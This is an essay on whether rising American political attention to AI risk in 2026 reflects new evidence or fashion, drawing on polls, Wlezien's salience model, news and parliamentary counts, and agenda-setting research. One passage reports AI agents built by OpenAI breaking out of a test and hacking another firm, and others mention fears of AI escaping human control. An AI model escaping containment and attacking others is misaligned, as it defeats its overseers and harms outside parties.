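# Whether Political Attention to AI Risk Follows New Evidence or Fashion, and How to Tell

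## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) and the data centers that run it became prominent subjects in American politics in 2026. In September, 73% of US adults said they were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet when the polling firm Cygnal asked voters after the November midterm elections what had driven their vote, AI came last, at 1%, as Mills reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

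People usually explain a rise in alarm like this by saying either that the public learned something or that it followed a fashion. The difference matters in practice because a legislature that mistakes fashion for evidence may write rules against a danger nobody has shown to exist, while the opposite mistake may leave a real danger unaddressed. But both explanations are cruder than they look, and so is the idea that "attention" is a single thing that went up.

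### Concern and salience

The two polls are compatible because they measured different things. **Concern** is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, whatever its rank among other issues. **Salience** is how much attention and weight the public, the press or politicians give an issue compared with others. A person can sincerely tell a pollster they are worried about AI and still not consider it when voting.

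About two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). An early summer poll of about 3,000 registered voters measured both concern and priority. It found that 27% thought AI likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters held the fear without ranking the issue in their top two, which leaves roughly 2% who did both. The "don't care" in that title goes too far, because voters limited to two issues may care a good deal about a third.

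Limited attention is part of what salience means. The political scientists Alexander Kustov and James Dennison, writing in Good Authority (2024), point out that people have limited time and mental bandwidth, so news of a flood can push crime or health care out of mind even if neither has improved. In November 2026 about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). AI ranks low partly because voters are more worried about other things, such as the price of groceries.

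Scholars constantly use the word "salience" but seldom define it, as Wlezien complained in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003). Wlezien proposed separating two things that surveys mix together, how important an issue is to a voter (I) and how much of a problem it is (P), meaning the distance between what the voter wants and what the voter is getting. An important problem is the product of the two, I × P, so the "most important problem" that Gallup has asked Americans about for decades is the issue with the largest product.

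Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5 and rates its troubles at 4, for a product of 2.0. The same voter gives AI a weight of 0.3 and rates its troubles at 5, for a product of 1.5, and so names the economy. If prices then ease and the economy's troubles fall to 2, its product drops to 1.0, and the voter names AI without having changed any opinion about it. A rise in mentions of AI that happens this way is explained by the economy, so it has to be subtracted before anyone asks whether evidence or fashion explains the rest.

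The 1% includes only people for whom AI was the main thing driving their vote. In the exit polls behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Politicians can also take up AI well before the public does. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, counted more than 1,200 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, when AI was not on Gallup's list of most important issues. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he nonetheless predicted that AI would be the leading issue of the 2028 presidential election.

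### Four ways attention can rise

**New evidence** here means a previously unavailable fact that is more likely if the risk is high than if it is low, or the reverse. **Fashion** means a rise in attention that happens because others are attending to the risk, and that could have come earlier, later or not at all given the same facts. Many real surges in attention fit neither definition well, and the example of an invented town helps show why.

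A town of 6,000 people sits below an earth dam that holds back its reservoir. For twenty years hardly anyone mentioned the dam. This spring, half the letters in the local paper are about it.

Perhaps the hazard grew. A wet winter opened a leak at the foot of the dam, and a gauge that had shown 2 litres a minute for years now shows 20. People are writing letters because the dam is more dangerous than it was last year.

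Or perhaps people learned of a hazard that had not changed. An engineer drilled into the dam for the first time and found loose sand where the drawings show clay. The builders put the sand there in 1961, so the dam is as dangerous as it has always been, and the town was wrong to be calm for twenty years. This case and the leak both involve new evidence, but they call for different responses. After the leak, it is urgent to find out whether the flow is still increasing, while after the drilling, somebody should look up what else the same builders put up in the 1960s.

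In another version of the story, the engineer drilled in 1998 and the report has been in the town library ever since. The town finally takes in what it says when a newcomer reads it aloud at a council meeting. This is **late recognition**, when people start paying attention to facts that were already public. People who insist on a choice between evidence and fashion tend to call it fashion because they find no new fact, which is unfair to the newcomer, who is right about the sand.

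In the last version, there is no leak and nobody has drilled anything. A family on Mill Street puts up a lawn sign about the dam. The neighbours suppose the family must know something and put up signs of their own, and by May a house without a sign looks careless. The neighbours may be acting sensibly. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that following those who went before can be each person's best choice, whatever their own information suggests. But a whole street can agree this way without anyone having looked at the dam.

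A graph of letters per week could look the same in all four versions. Checking whether something new happened just before the letters began isn't enough to tell them apart, because a new fact is not always new evidence. Film of a concrete dam bursting abroad is recent and frightening, but it is about as likely to appear on the evening news whether the town's own earth dam is sound or rotten, so the town learns almost nothing about its dam from the film. Somebody who sees it may still go to the library, read the 1998 report, and become worried for good reason, even though the event that prompted them was irrelevant.

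With AI, it is easy to confuse a hazard that has grown with one that has only now been discovered. The hazard has grown if a new model can break into networks that no earlier model could. If a new test shows that models already in wide use mislead people, only the knowledge of the hazard is new.

### The counterfactual test

Telling these histories apart means asking whether attention would have risen without the new facts, and whether the facts would have raised it if others had not been paying attention too.

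| Would attention have risen without the new facts? | Would the facts have raised it without the crowd? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | New evidence |
| Yes | No | Fashion, or late recognition of older facts |
| No | No | New evidence that needed a crowd to carry it |
| Yes | Yes | Either would have been enough |

Fashion and late recognition share a row because in both cases attention rose with no new fact to explain it. They differ in whether the old facts are enough to persuade someone. One test is to show the 1998 report to a resident who has been abroad all year and has seen no lawn signs. If the report worries that resident, the town's attention is late recognition, and if it doesn't, the attention is fashion driven by the signs.

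The case in the row with two noes is awkward and probably common. Imagine that the newspaper printed the jump from 2 litres to 20 on page six and nobody reacted until the Mill Street sign went up, but that the neighbours would have ignored the sign if they had not half remembered the story. It then makes no sense to ask what percentage of the alarm was due to evidence. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, lecture notes on the 1992 paper, describes the same pattern in eating habits: when behaviour has already converged, a little new public information can tip everyone towards oat bran or red wine. When people are ready to react, a small fact can have a very large effect, so the size of their reaction is a poor guide to the importance of the fact.

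Nobody can rerun a year without the facts, so the test relies on indirect checks. One is to compare dates, since attention that rises before a fact becomes public cannot be a response to it. Another is to look for earlier occasions when people heard much the same thing and did nothing.

In September 2026, a researcher who had just quit the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, and within two days members of both parties in Congress were echoing the alarm. Others, including Anthropic's own chief executive, had given similar warnings for years, but this time the "tone and timing struck a nerve", as VandeHei and Allen put it in *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (2026). Because the claim was familiar, the reaction could reflect fashion. But Washington was already rattled by an incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI, a rival company, broke out of a test and hacked another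 firm. If that is why the warning struck a nerve, Congress was responding indirectly to new evidence. Telling which explanation is right requires establishing how strong each piece of evidence was and when it came out, as well as how politicians reacted.

### Why the answer does not settle the risk

Where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Philosophers call confusing the two the genetic fallacy. Even if the town is worried purely because of fashion, the dam may still fail next week. The family on Mill Street knew nothing about the dam and could be right by luck. In the version with the unread report, the dam was just as unsafe during the years when nobody wrote a letter, because the sand was already in it.

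A crowd can be right even when most of its members are copying others, because the first to act may have had good evidence. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), learning by watching others can pool scattered information efficiently, but it can also produce bad decisions or stop learning altogether.

The cause of the attention affects how much the crowd's worry should count as evidence. If 3,000 residents each went to look at the leak and came home worried, their agreement is strong evidence, but if they put up lawn signs because their neighbors had, it counts for about as much as the first sign. A finding of fashion therefore removes one argument for the danger, that so many people fear it, and doesn't affect the others.

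Critics of the AI alarm sometimes make both kinds of case in a single essay. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) objects that people in the AI field amplify every piece of confirming evidence without qualification, and also argues that nuclear launches need several humans and that banks keep backups offline. A reader could accept the complaint about amplification and would still have to check whether the claims about launches and backups are true.

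### Two subjects under one name

The political argument of 2026 ran together two subjects that need separate verdicts.

AI risk means harm caused by AI systems or by people using them. It includes cyberattacks, deepfakes, lost jobs and, in the gravest forecasts, the loss of human control. Much of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them by training very large programs on enormous amounts of text and other data. VandeHei and Allen note that the big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and McGuire describes leading American laboratories holding back their most advanced models for fear of misuse. Evidence about AI risk can therefore exist for some time before anyone outside the companies has access to it, and public attention can follow it only once it comes out.

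The other subject is the effects of data centres. A data centre is a large building full of computers, with the power and cooling they need. Companies use them to train and run AI models, and also to run many ordinary services such as video streaming. Most Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their community, chiefly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). In principle, anyone can check these effects against a bill or a meter. Those readings are unrelated to the evidence on whether a future model will escape control, such as a frightening laboratory test result.

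The two do mix in people's minds. Voters sided against data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot contests that November. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, thought broader anxieties about AI had shaped how people saw the buildings, but he also warned against dismissing complaints about bills and water as irrational. People in Cygnal's focus groups called the centres "soulless", and some apparently wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Ballots don't record voters' reasons, so the same vote could come from someone who had read the utility's rate filing or someone who had read about human extinction, and the facts that would justify one of those votes would not justify the other.

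## Measuring what has risen

Comparing attention with evidence requires a measure of attention, and all the usual ones miss something. Pollsters ask people to name a problem, rate a list of issues, or say what drove their vote or how worried they are. Researchers who want a longer or more detailed record count news articles, web searches and speeches in parliament.

### The open question

Gallup's question about the country's most important problem doesn't offer a list of answers, so people mention AI only if they think of it themselves. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, put a similar question to registered voters in July 2026, asking which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, 9% government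 ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% health care. Pew's table lists only answers given by at least 4% of voters, and AI fell short of that.

The drawback is that each person gives only one answer, so a voter for whom AI is a close second counts the same as one who has never thought about it. Wlezien scores an issue as I × P, its importance times how badly things stand. AI can climb from last place to first with its score unchanged if the scores of other issues fall, as happens here for an invented voter with three issues on their mind.

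| Issue | I | P in spring | I × P in spring | P in autumn | I × P in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 0.40 | 5 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| War | 0.35 | 4 | 1.4 | 2 | 0.7 |
| AI | 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 |

By autumn prices have eased and the war has quietened down, so the voter who named the economy in spring now names AI. If every voter were like this one, the share naming AI would rise from zero to 100%.

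The same arithmetic can hide a real change. Suppose AI's troubles had jumped from 4 to 7 in spring while everything else stayed the same. AI's score would rise to 1.75, still below the economy's 2.0, so the voter would keep naming the economy and the poll would not show the increase.

Wlezien tested the idea on answers Gallup collected from 1973 to 2000, using two outside measures of trouble: an index of leading economic indicators, and the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. When the economic index worsened by a point, economic answers rose by about 1.4 percentage points at the expense of foreign-policy answers, which fell by about 0.5, and all other answers, which fell by about 1.0. Together the two measures accounted for about 73% of the variation in economic answers, just under 60% for foreign affairs and 68% for everything else. Changes in importance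 could explain at most the remainder, some of which is sampling error. AI would belong to "everything else", a category that surged in the late 1990s largely because the economy was doing well and Russia looked less threatening.

A more recent case comes from October 2025, during a government shutdown. The Daily Beast reported that 28% of Gallup's respondents named the government or poor leadership as the top problem. The economy came second at 24%, even though official figures that month showed inflation climbing to 3%.

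### Lists, votes and worries

A poll that lists issues helps people remember them, but respondents can't choose an issue that isn't listed. In February 2026 a pollster asked likely voters which of eight issues would matter most to their vote. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) gives the full list: the economy, immigration, national security, health care, education, energy policy, taxes and climate change. AI was not included, so a voter who cared most about it would have had to pick something else.

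Other pollsters avoid the problem of the single answer by letting people rate each issue separately, but many issues then get high ratings. In Pew's autumn survey, 84% of registered voters said the economy was very important to their vote (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*), but 73% said the same of the future of democracy, 68% of health care, 62% of education, 59% of immigration and 57% of foreign policy. Wlezien found that scales from "very important" to "not important at all" barely distinguish between issues. If a poll finds that most voters call AI very important, that figure is worth comparing with the ratings of the least exciting issues on the same list.

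Questions about what drove a vote seem closer to real behaviour, but they still rely on people's accounts of their own motives. The results depend heavily on whether voters are asked for their single most important issue or for any issue that mattered to them. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on exit polls in which a majority called data centres a top issue. Four days later, Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) concluded that it had been an affordability election, in which data centres were the part voters could see.

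Cygnal's founder gave the firm's 1% figure in a webinar, and Mills's report of the event doesn't include the exact wording. But when Cygnal asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug makers, so people who hadn't voted on AI still wanted something done about it.

Worry questions measure concern, but their weakness is that the pollster names the threat. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck of survey results from early 2026 by Blue Rose Research, reports that 56% of respondents were concerned that over the next year they or a family member would lose a job because of AI, while only 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job at all in that time. Everyone in the first group should also be in the second, so mentioning AI seems to have produced some of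 the worry the question was supposed to measure.

In rankings built from worry questions, as in the invented voter's table, an issue can move up because others have moved down. Health care topped Gallup's list of domestic worries in spring 2026, ten points ahead of the economy, after the two had roughly tied the year before. Word & Brown's *Healthcare Tops U.S. Domestic Concerns as Overall Worry Declines, Gallup Finds* (2026) reports that worry about health care had not changed, while worry about inflation had dropped six points and no issue had risen significantly.

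### The American record in 2026

The Blue Rose deck also has the most direct evidence that AI became a higher priority. It ranks AI 29th of 39 issues and reports that AI rose in importance more than any other issue over the past year. That slide gives no question wording, date or sample size, though other surveys in the deck ran from December 2025 to March 2026.

The rise may well be real, but its size is hard to judge. An issue near the bottom has plenty of room to climb, and if Blue Rose measured importance by asking people to weigh issues against each other, AI could have gained because people were calmer about inflation, as Gallup's spring figures suggest they were. By the autumn, however, the United States was at war with Iran, and energy prices were 20.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*. On Wlezien's account, both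 would push AI down people's lists of important issues even if people were growing more worried about it.

In autumn polls, voters put other issues ahead of AI. Lange (2026) reported in *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* that 48% of registered voters called the cost of living their top issue just before the election. The economy, health care and the Iran war led Gallup's ranking of midterm issues, published five days before the vote in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). A survey by AP-NORC, the Associated Press's polling partnership with the University of Chicago, also put living costs well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

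Congress seems to have expected this. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior congressional staff in the spring. Only 6% thought AI or data centres would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% said inflation and the cost of living. The survey measures what staff believed about voters, which can matter as much for legislation as what voters believed.

| When (2026) | What the pollster asked | Where AI came | Source |
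|---|---|---|---|
| Around January to March | Importance of 39 issues (wording not published) | 29th, with the largest rise in a year | Blue Rose Research |
| February | Most important of eight listed issues | Not on the list | Rasmussen Reports |
| April | Staffers' guess at voters' top three issues | 6%, including data centres | Punchbowl News |
| July | One issue candidates should talk about, no list | Under 4% | Daniller and colleagues |
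| October | Issues that matter most in the midterm | Outside the top three | Saad |
| November | What drove your vote (wording not published) | 1%, last | Mills |

The third column doesn't show a trend, because each row is based on a different question. But on every measure that included AI, it was a low priority for most voters throughout the year.

Measuring a trend requires the same pollster to ask the same question repeatedly. Bentley University and Gallup have done this for general attitudes toward AI since 2023, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the results. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and rose to 39% in 2026. The 2026 figure is a sharp rise from 2025 but almost no change from 2023. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly reversed less sharply. After two years of gains, it slipped from 31% to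 27% in 2026 but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

Two of Gallup's results go beyond a return to 2023 levels. The share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years is now 79%, compared with 73% in 2025 and 75% before that. Among adults under 30, the "more harm than good" share was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults' views of AI had therefore begun to worsen by 2025, while those of the public as a whole were still improving, so the events of 2026 alone can't explain the change among young adults.

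AP-NORC also found that Americans were more worried about AI's effects on the environment than a year earlier (PBS News, *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026). So the rise to be explained in the United States is mainly a rise in concern, steepest among the young, along with a rise in priority from a very low starting point.

### News, searches and speeches

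News data go back further than polls and allow finer dating. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) measures the share of each year's Wall Street Journal articles that dealt with AI risks. A share is better than a count of articles, because a newspaper that publishes more of everything will also publish more about AI. The share was low before 2016, and AI risk has been a prominent and persistent topic since then. The newspaper's readers had therefore been hearing about the subject for a decade before the 2026 midterms, so political attention to it could be late recognition.

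News counts of "AI risk" combine many different kinds of harm. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted the harms reported in more than 12,000 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In American outlets, 37% of articles covered social, economic or environmental harms, 31% covered deliberate misuse, and 20% covered failures and dangers of the AI systems themselves. Misuse stories in right-leaning outlets included complaints that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda. A simple count adds those stories to ones about humanity losing control. The sample also leans towards free websites, because many other articles were paywalled or no longer available. The Wall Street Journal series stops at the end of 2025 and this one in October 2024, so neither can be used to date anything that happened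 in the summer of 2026.

Tone is even harder to interpret. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026), which compares the lessons readers draw from AI stories in different regions, finds that North American coverage is more cautionary than coverage elsewhere, and that this is strongly associated with a general tendency towards negative news in North America. Some of the gloom in North American articles about AI therefore reflects how negative the region's news is in general, so a researcher who wants to use tone as a sign of alarm should compare it with the tone of the same papers' stories on other subjects.

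Web searches record attention day by day and without an interviewer, so they are useful for dating a surge, but they are a poor guide to what people feel. Google's public index scales a search term against its own busiest period, so a score of 100 marks a peak and doesn't show how many people were searching. Many people who search for "AI" are looking for a chatbot to help with their homework. Narrower phrases, such as "data center electricity bill", come closer to measuring concern, but they may get few searches.

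The best count for politicians comes from *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), which covers 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, including the US House of Representatives. Words related to AI and automation appeared in 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18% to about 34%. Multiplying these percentages shows that speeches on AI and work tripled from about 0.2% to 0.6% of all speeches, which accounts for roughly three-fifths of the total increase in speeches on AI and automation.

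Politicians outside the United States started talking about AI more, but most of them were not warning about it. Of the responses proposed in speeches about AI and work, 55% were for adoption and investment and 22% for regulation or restriction. Even the proposed regulation was often about copyright and the creative industries. American speakers were among the most inclined to present AI as an opportunity. The study covers AI and employment, so it doesn't show how legislators talked about cyberattacks or extinction, and it ends before the summer's political argument in the United States.

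*Policy and Governance*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covers more countries and a longer period. It counted 1,889 mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 75 countries in 2024, up 21% in a year and more than ninefold since 2016. That is about 25 mentions per country, while Chueri and Törnberg's search found around 175 speeches per parliament per year. The gap must come mostly from what each team chose to count, which is a reason to trust the trends in such counts more than the counts themselves. The next year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), found legislative activity still growing at every level, with American states passing a record number of AI bills while federal policy moved towards deregulation.

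Meanwhile, people worldwide became both more hopeful and more nervous about AI. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports that the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous rose to 52%. A single scale from "for" to "against" would not have shown both increases.

### Common misreadings

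The easiest mistake is to compare polls that asked different things. Khatib's article reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy "extremely important" and that 84% did so in Pew's survey three weeks earlier. But Pew's 84% had called it "very important", which is a lower standard. Comparing the two figures directly would wrongly suggest that the economy's importance to voters had collapsed during an energy-price shock.

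One slide in Blue Rose's deck shows a starker effect of question wording. Asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% of people were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Asked about the future development of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic. A campaigner who quoted the second result for last year and the first for this year could describe a collapse in public confidence that never happened. Lundry found that wording matters on ballots too, with the side restricting data centres doing about 12 points better when the ballot text used the words "data center".

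Treating worry as priority is just as common. The Washington Examiner's *Healthcare overtakes economy as top voter worry in Gallup poll* states that 80% of Democrats in Gallup's spring survey called health care their "No. 1 concern". But respondents rated each issue separately, so they could be worried about several at once. Half of all Americans were worried about inflation, and even more were worried about health care. The 80% were very worried about health care, and many of them may have been equally worried about something else. People make the same mistake when they assume that the large majorities who say they fear AI will base their votes on it.

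Polls from groups with a stake in the answer need more care, but they shouldn't be dismissed automatically. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll that the campaign group Climate Power published after the midterms, which gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas. In Pew's July survey, 22% of adults agreed with the Democrats on AI policy, 23% with the Republicans and 51% with neither, the highest share for "neither" on any of the twelve issues in the survey. The two polls had different subjects, populations and dates, so both could be right. But with half the public siding with neither party on AI, a question that offered only those two options could produce a large lead for one of them. The full questionnaire would show whether Climate Power's question did so.

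Any pollster can collect bad data, whatever its motives. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents and synthetic surveys generated by AI among the year's hazards. One partial safeguard is to look for agreement between pollsters who would like different answers. Blue Rose and Cygnal, a Republican firm, both found AI at or near the bottom of voters' priorities. Blue Rose had some reason to hope AI would rank higher, because it tests which messages win support for Democrats and reports that populist videos about AI do so better than videos on other topics.

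## How attention can rise without new facts

American concern about AI rose in 2026, but people may not have learned anything new about it. Social scientists have long studied how subjects such as pollution, inflation and crime gain public attention, and they have described several ways this can happen while the facts stay the same. Each leaves somewhat different traces in polls, news counts and legislation, although learning from new evidence would leave some of the same ones.

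### Downs's five stages

Around 1970 Americans became alarmed about the environment much faster than the environment itself was changing. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, explained the alarm as part of an **issue-attention cycle** that many domestic problems go through, almost always in this order:

1. A bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are already alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed.
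2. A dramatic series of events, or something else, alarms the public. People are also confident that somebody can fix the problem fairly quickly.
3. People slowly realise what a fix would cost, often because the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Cars cause smog, and drivers want to keep their cars.
4. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own second stage.
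5. The issue settles into a long period of lesser attention with occasional revivals.

Downs thought the alarm had a real basis. He wrote that conditions are usually far worse in the first stage than by the time the public takes an interest, and gave racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples. Much of the alarm in his second stage is therefore late recognition of an existing problem. The facts about the problem don't explain why the alarm came when it did, or why it faded with the problem unsolved. Simonpoli (2023) applies the cycle to the murder of George Floyd in 2020, after which protests filled the news for months and then largely left it. Nearly three years later, police were still fatally shooting black Americans at a rate of 6 per million, against 2.4 per million for white Americans.

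Downs expected a problem to go through the cycle when it meets three conditions: most people don't suffer from it themselves, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting in itself or has stopped being so. The sufferers he had in mind usually made up less than 15% of the population, too few to keep everyone else interested. An increase in electricity prices across a region would fail the first condition, because every household would see it in its monthly bill. On Downs's account, attention to data centres should last longer where they raise bills than where people have only read about them.

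### What lasts after interest fades

Downs relied on his own impression of how the public behaved. Peters and Hogwood (*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, 1985) looked for the cycle in the structure of the US government. They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Founding an agency usually takes a law, a budget and staff, so it is a stronger sign of political attention than a speech.

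Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Agriculture peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. Environmental policy was the most concentrated, with 67% of its changes in the 1970s and none before the 1960s.

Downs predicted that a problem would get more attention after its cycle than before it. Peters and Hogwood agreed, reporting that activity in five policy areas was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before. This support is weaker than it sounds, because one of the five areas, education, was busiest in the 1970s by their own count, and the data include no later decade to compare. The "decades" also differ in length, because the 1930s start in 1933 and the 1970s run to mid-1982. Dividing the published counts by the length of each period gives a fairer comparison for the areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s.

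| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before the peak | Changes per year after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |

Activity rose in three areas and fell in two, and the increase in defence was partly due to the Cold War, a real change in the world. Downs's prediction might still be right, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

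There is better evidence that governments keep rebuilding the organisations they set up during a surge of attention. In commerce, 38% of the changes in the 1930s replaced an existing organisation with a new one, compared with 76% in the 1940s. An agency founded in a year of alarm may still be publishing statistics a decade later, which gives reporters a steady supply of material on a subject the public has mostly forgotten.

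Peters and Hogwood also compared their peaks with the answers to Gallup's "most important problem" question in 79 polls. In seven of twelve policy areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked a decade later. Government activity peaked first only in welfare. Decades are too coarse to date a surge that took one summer, but the pattern is a reason to treat a wave of new agencies as a late sign of attention, which may appear when public concern has already fallen.

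### Agenda-setting

**Agenda-setting** is the influence of news coverage on which subjects people consider important. When editors give a subject more space, people see it more often and conclude that it matters, even if their opinions about it stay the same.

In the classic study, *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. The voters had not definitely decided how to vote, and were asked what the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. McCombs and Shaw also sorted the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and newscasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. The emphasis voters gave to the main issues correlated with the emphasis in major stories at 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match, and with the emphasis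 in minor stories at 0.979.

McCombs and Shaw also tested whether these voters were just repeating the candidate they leaned towards. Among the 45 voters who had a preference, the voters' priorities matched all the news better than they matched news about their own side in 18 of 24 comparisons. But McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations didn't prove agenda-setting. Editors may cover what their readers already care about, and a war can worry editors and readers at the same time. The correlations also cover only a handful of issues, so giving them to three decimal places suggests more precision than the study had.

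*The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, a later overview by McCombs, counts more than 300 published studies of the effect and reports that the vast majority of comparisons give correlations of 0.50 or better. The effect sometimes fails completely, as when enormous coverage of President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky did not persuade most Americans to judge his presidency by it. McCombs argues that people follow the media's priorities when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. The correlation between newspapers' priorities and people's own was 0.29 among those with little need for such guidance and 0.68 among those with a lot. AI in 2026 is probably close to an ideal case for the effect, since many people expect it to affect their jobs and few feel they understand it.

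### Testing agenda-setting on viewers

An experiment can show whether coverage causes concern. For *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) paid residents of the New Haven, Connecticut, area to watch what they believed was the previous evening's network news. The researchers had edited the tapes, inserting old stories about one national problem and removing stories about others.

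In the first experiment, 13 people saw four stories about weaknesses in American defence, totalling 18 minutes over four days. Another 15 saw no defence stories. Defence rose from sixth to second among eight national problems in the first group's ranking, while its rank in the other group stayed stable. In the second experiment, with 14 or 15 people in each group, pollution rose from fifth to second among people who saw pollution stories, and defence rose from sixth to fourth among people who saw defence stories. Stories about inflation had no effect, apparently because viewers were already so worried about it, with an average score of 18.5 out of 20 at the start.

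The samples are tiny, and effectively even smaller than they look, because the researchers randomly assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people, and people in the same room may have influenced one another. Viewers completed the final questionnaire only 24 hours after the last broadcast, so the study can't show how long the effect lasts. It does show that editors can make viewers rank a problem as more important in a week when the problem itself has not changed.

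The inserted stories were real news reports, so viewers could have been learning true things they hadn't known. If so, the people who remembered most from the stories should have changed their priorities most. Iyengar and colleagues found no such relation, and the correlations were slightly negative. Recall is a rough test, since people can forget a story and keep what they learned from it. The number of objections viewers thought of while watching was a better predictor. Those who thought of more objections changed their priorities less, with a correlation of −0.40, and they tended to be the people who knew most about politics.

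The edited newscasts also altered how viewers judged the president, an effect called priming. In the second experiment, ratings of Jimmy Carter's record on defence correlated with ratings of his overall performance at 0.88 among viewers who saw the defence stories and 0.53 among those who didn't. A politician therefore has good reason to respond to heavy coverage of a subject, even when it contains nothing new.

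### Coverage and real conditions

Public attention that follows news coverage tracks events only if the coverage does too. G. Ray Funkhouser's *The Issues of the Sixties* (1973) compares news coverage in the 1960s with both public opinion and the realities behind the issues. Coverage in news magazines matched Gallup's record of the country's most important problems well, with a correlation of 0.78, but matched the realities much less well. Coverage of the Vietnam War, campus protests and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events themselves did. Funkhouser's companion paper, *Trends in Media Coverage of the Issues of the ′60s* (1973), concludes that prominent issues did not necessarily deserve the attention when they got it.

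An early peak in coverage can be justified, because reporters can see a war escalating before it reaches its worst. Funkhouser's comparison works best for problems whose seriousness can be measured immediately by counting troops or riots. It is harder to apply to a danger that lies mostly in the future, because attention should come before the harm.

In *Television News, Real-World Cues, and Changes in the Public Agenda* (1985), Roy Behr and Shanto Iyengar analyzed news coverage and real conditions together for energy, inflation and unemployment. They found that real conditions affect public concern in two ways. People notice prices when they shop, and they see news stories prompted by rising prices.

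Suppose, for example, that each extra point of inflation directly raises the share of people worried about it by 2 percentage points. It also leads to three more news stories a week, each of which raises the share by another 0.5 points. The total effect is 2 + (3 × 0.5) = 3.5 points. A researcher who looked only at the news would attribute all 3.5 points to the three stories, or about 1.2 points each, more than twice their true effect. Studies of agenda-setting are liable to make this mistake if they leave out a **real-world indicator**, a measure of the problem that doesn't depend on news coverage. The mistake would be easy to make with data centres, because people can learn of the same price rise from both their bills and the news.

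### Competition for room

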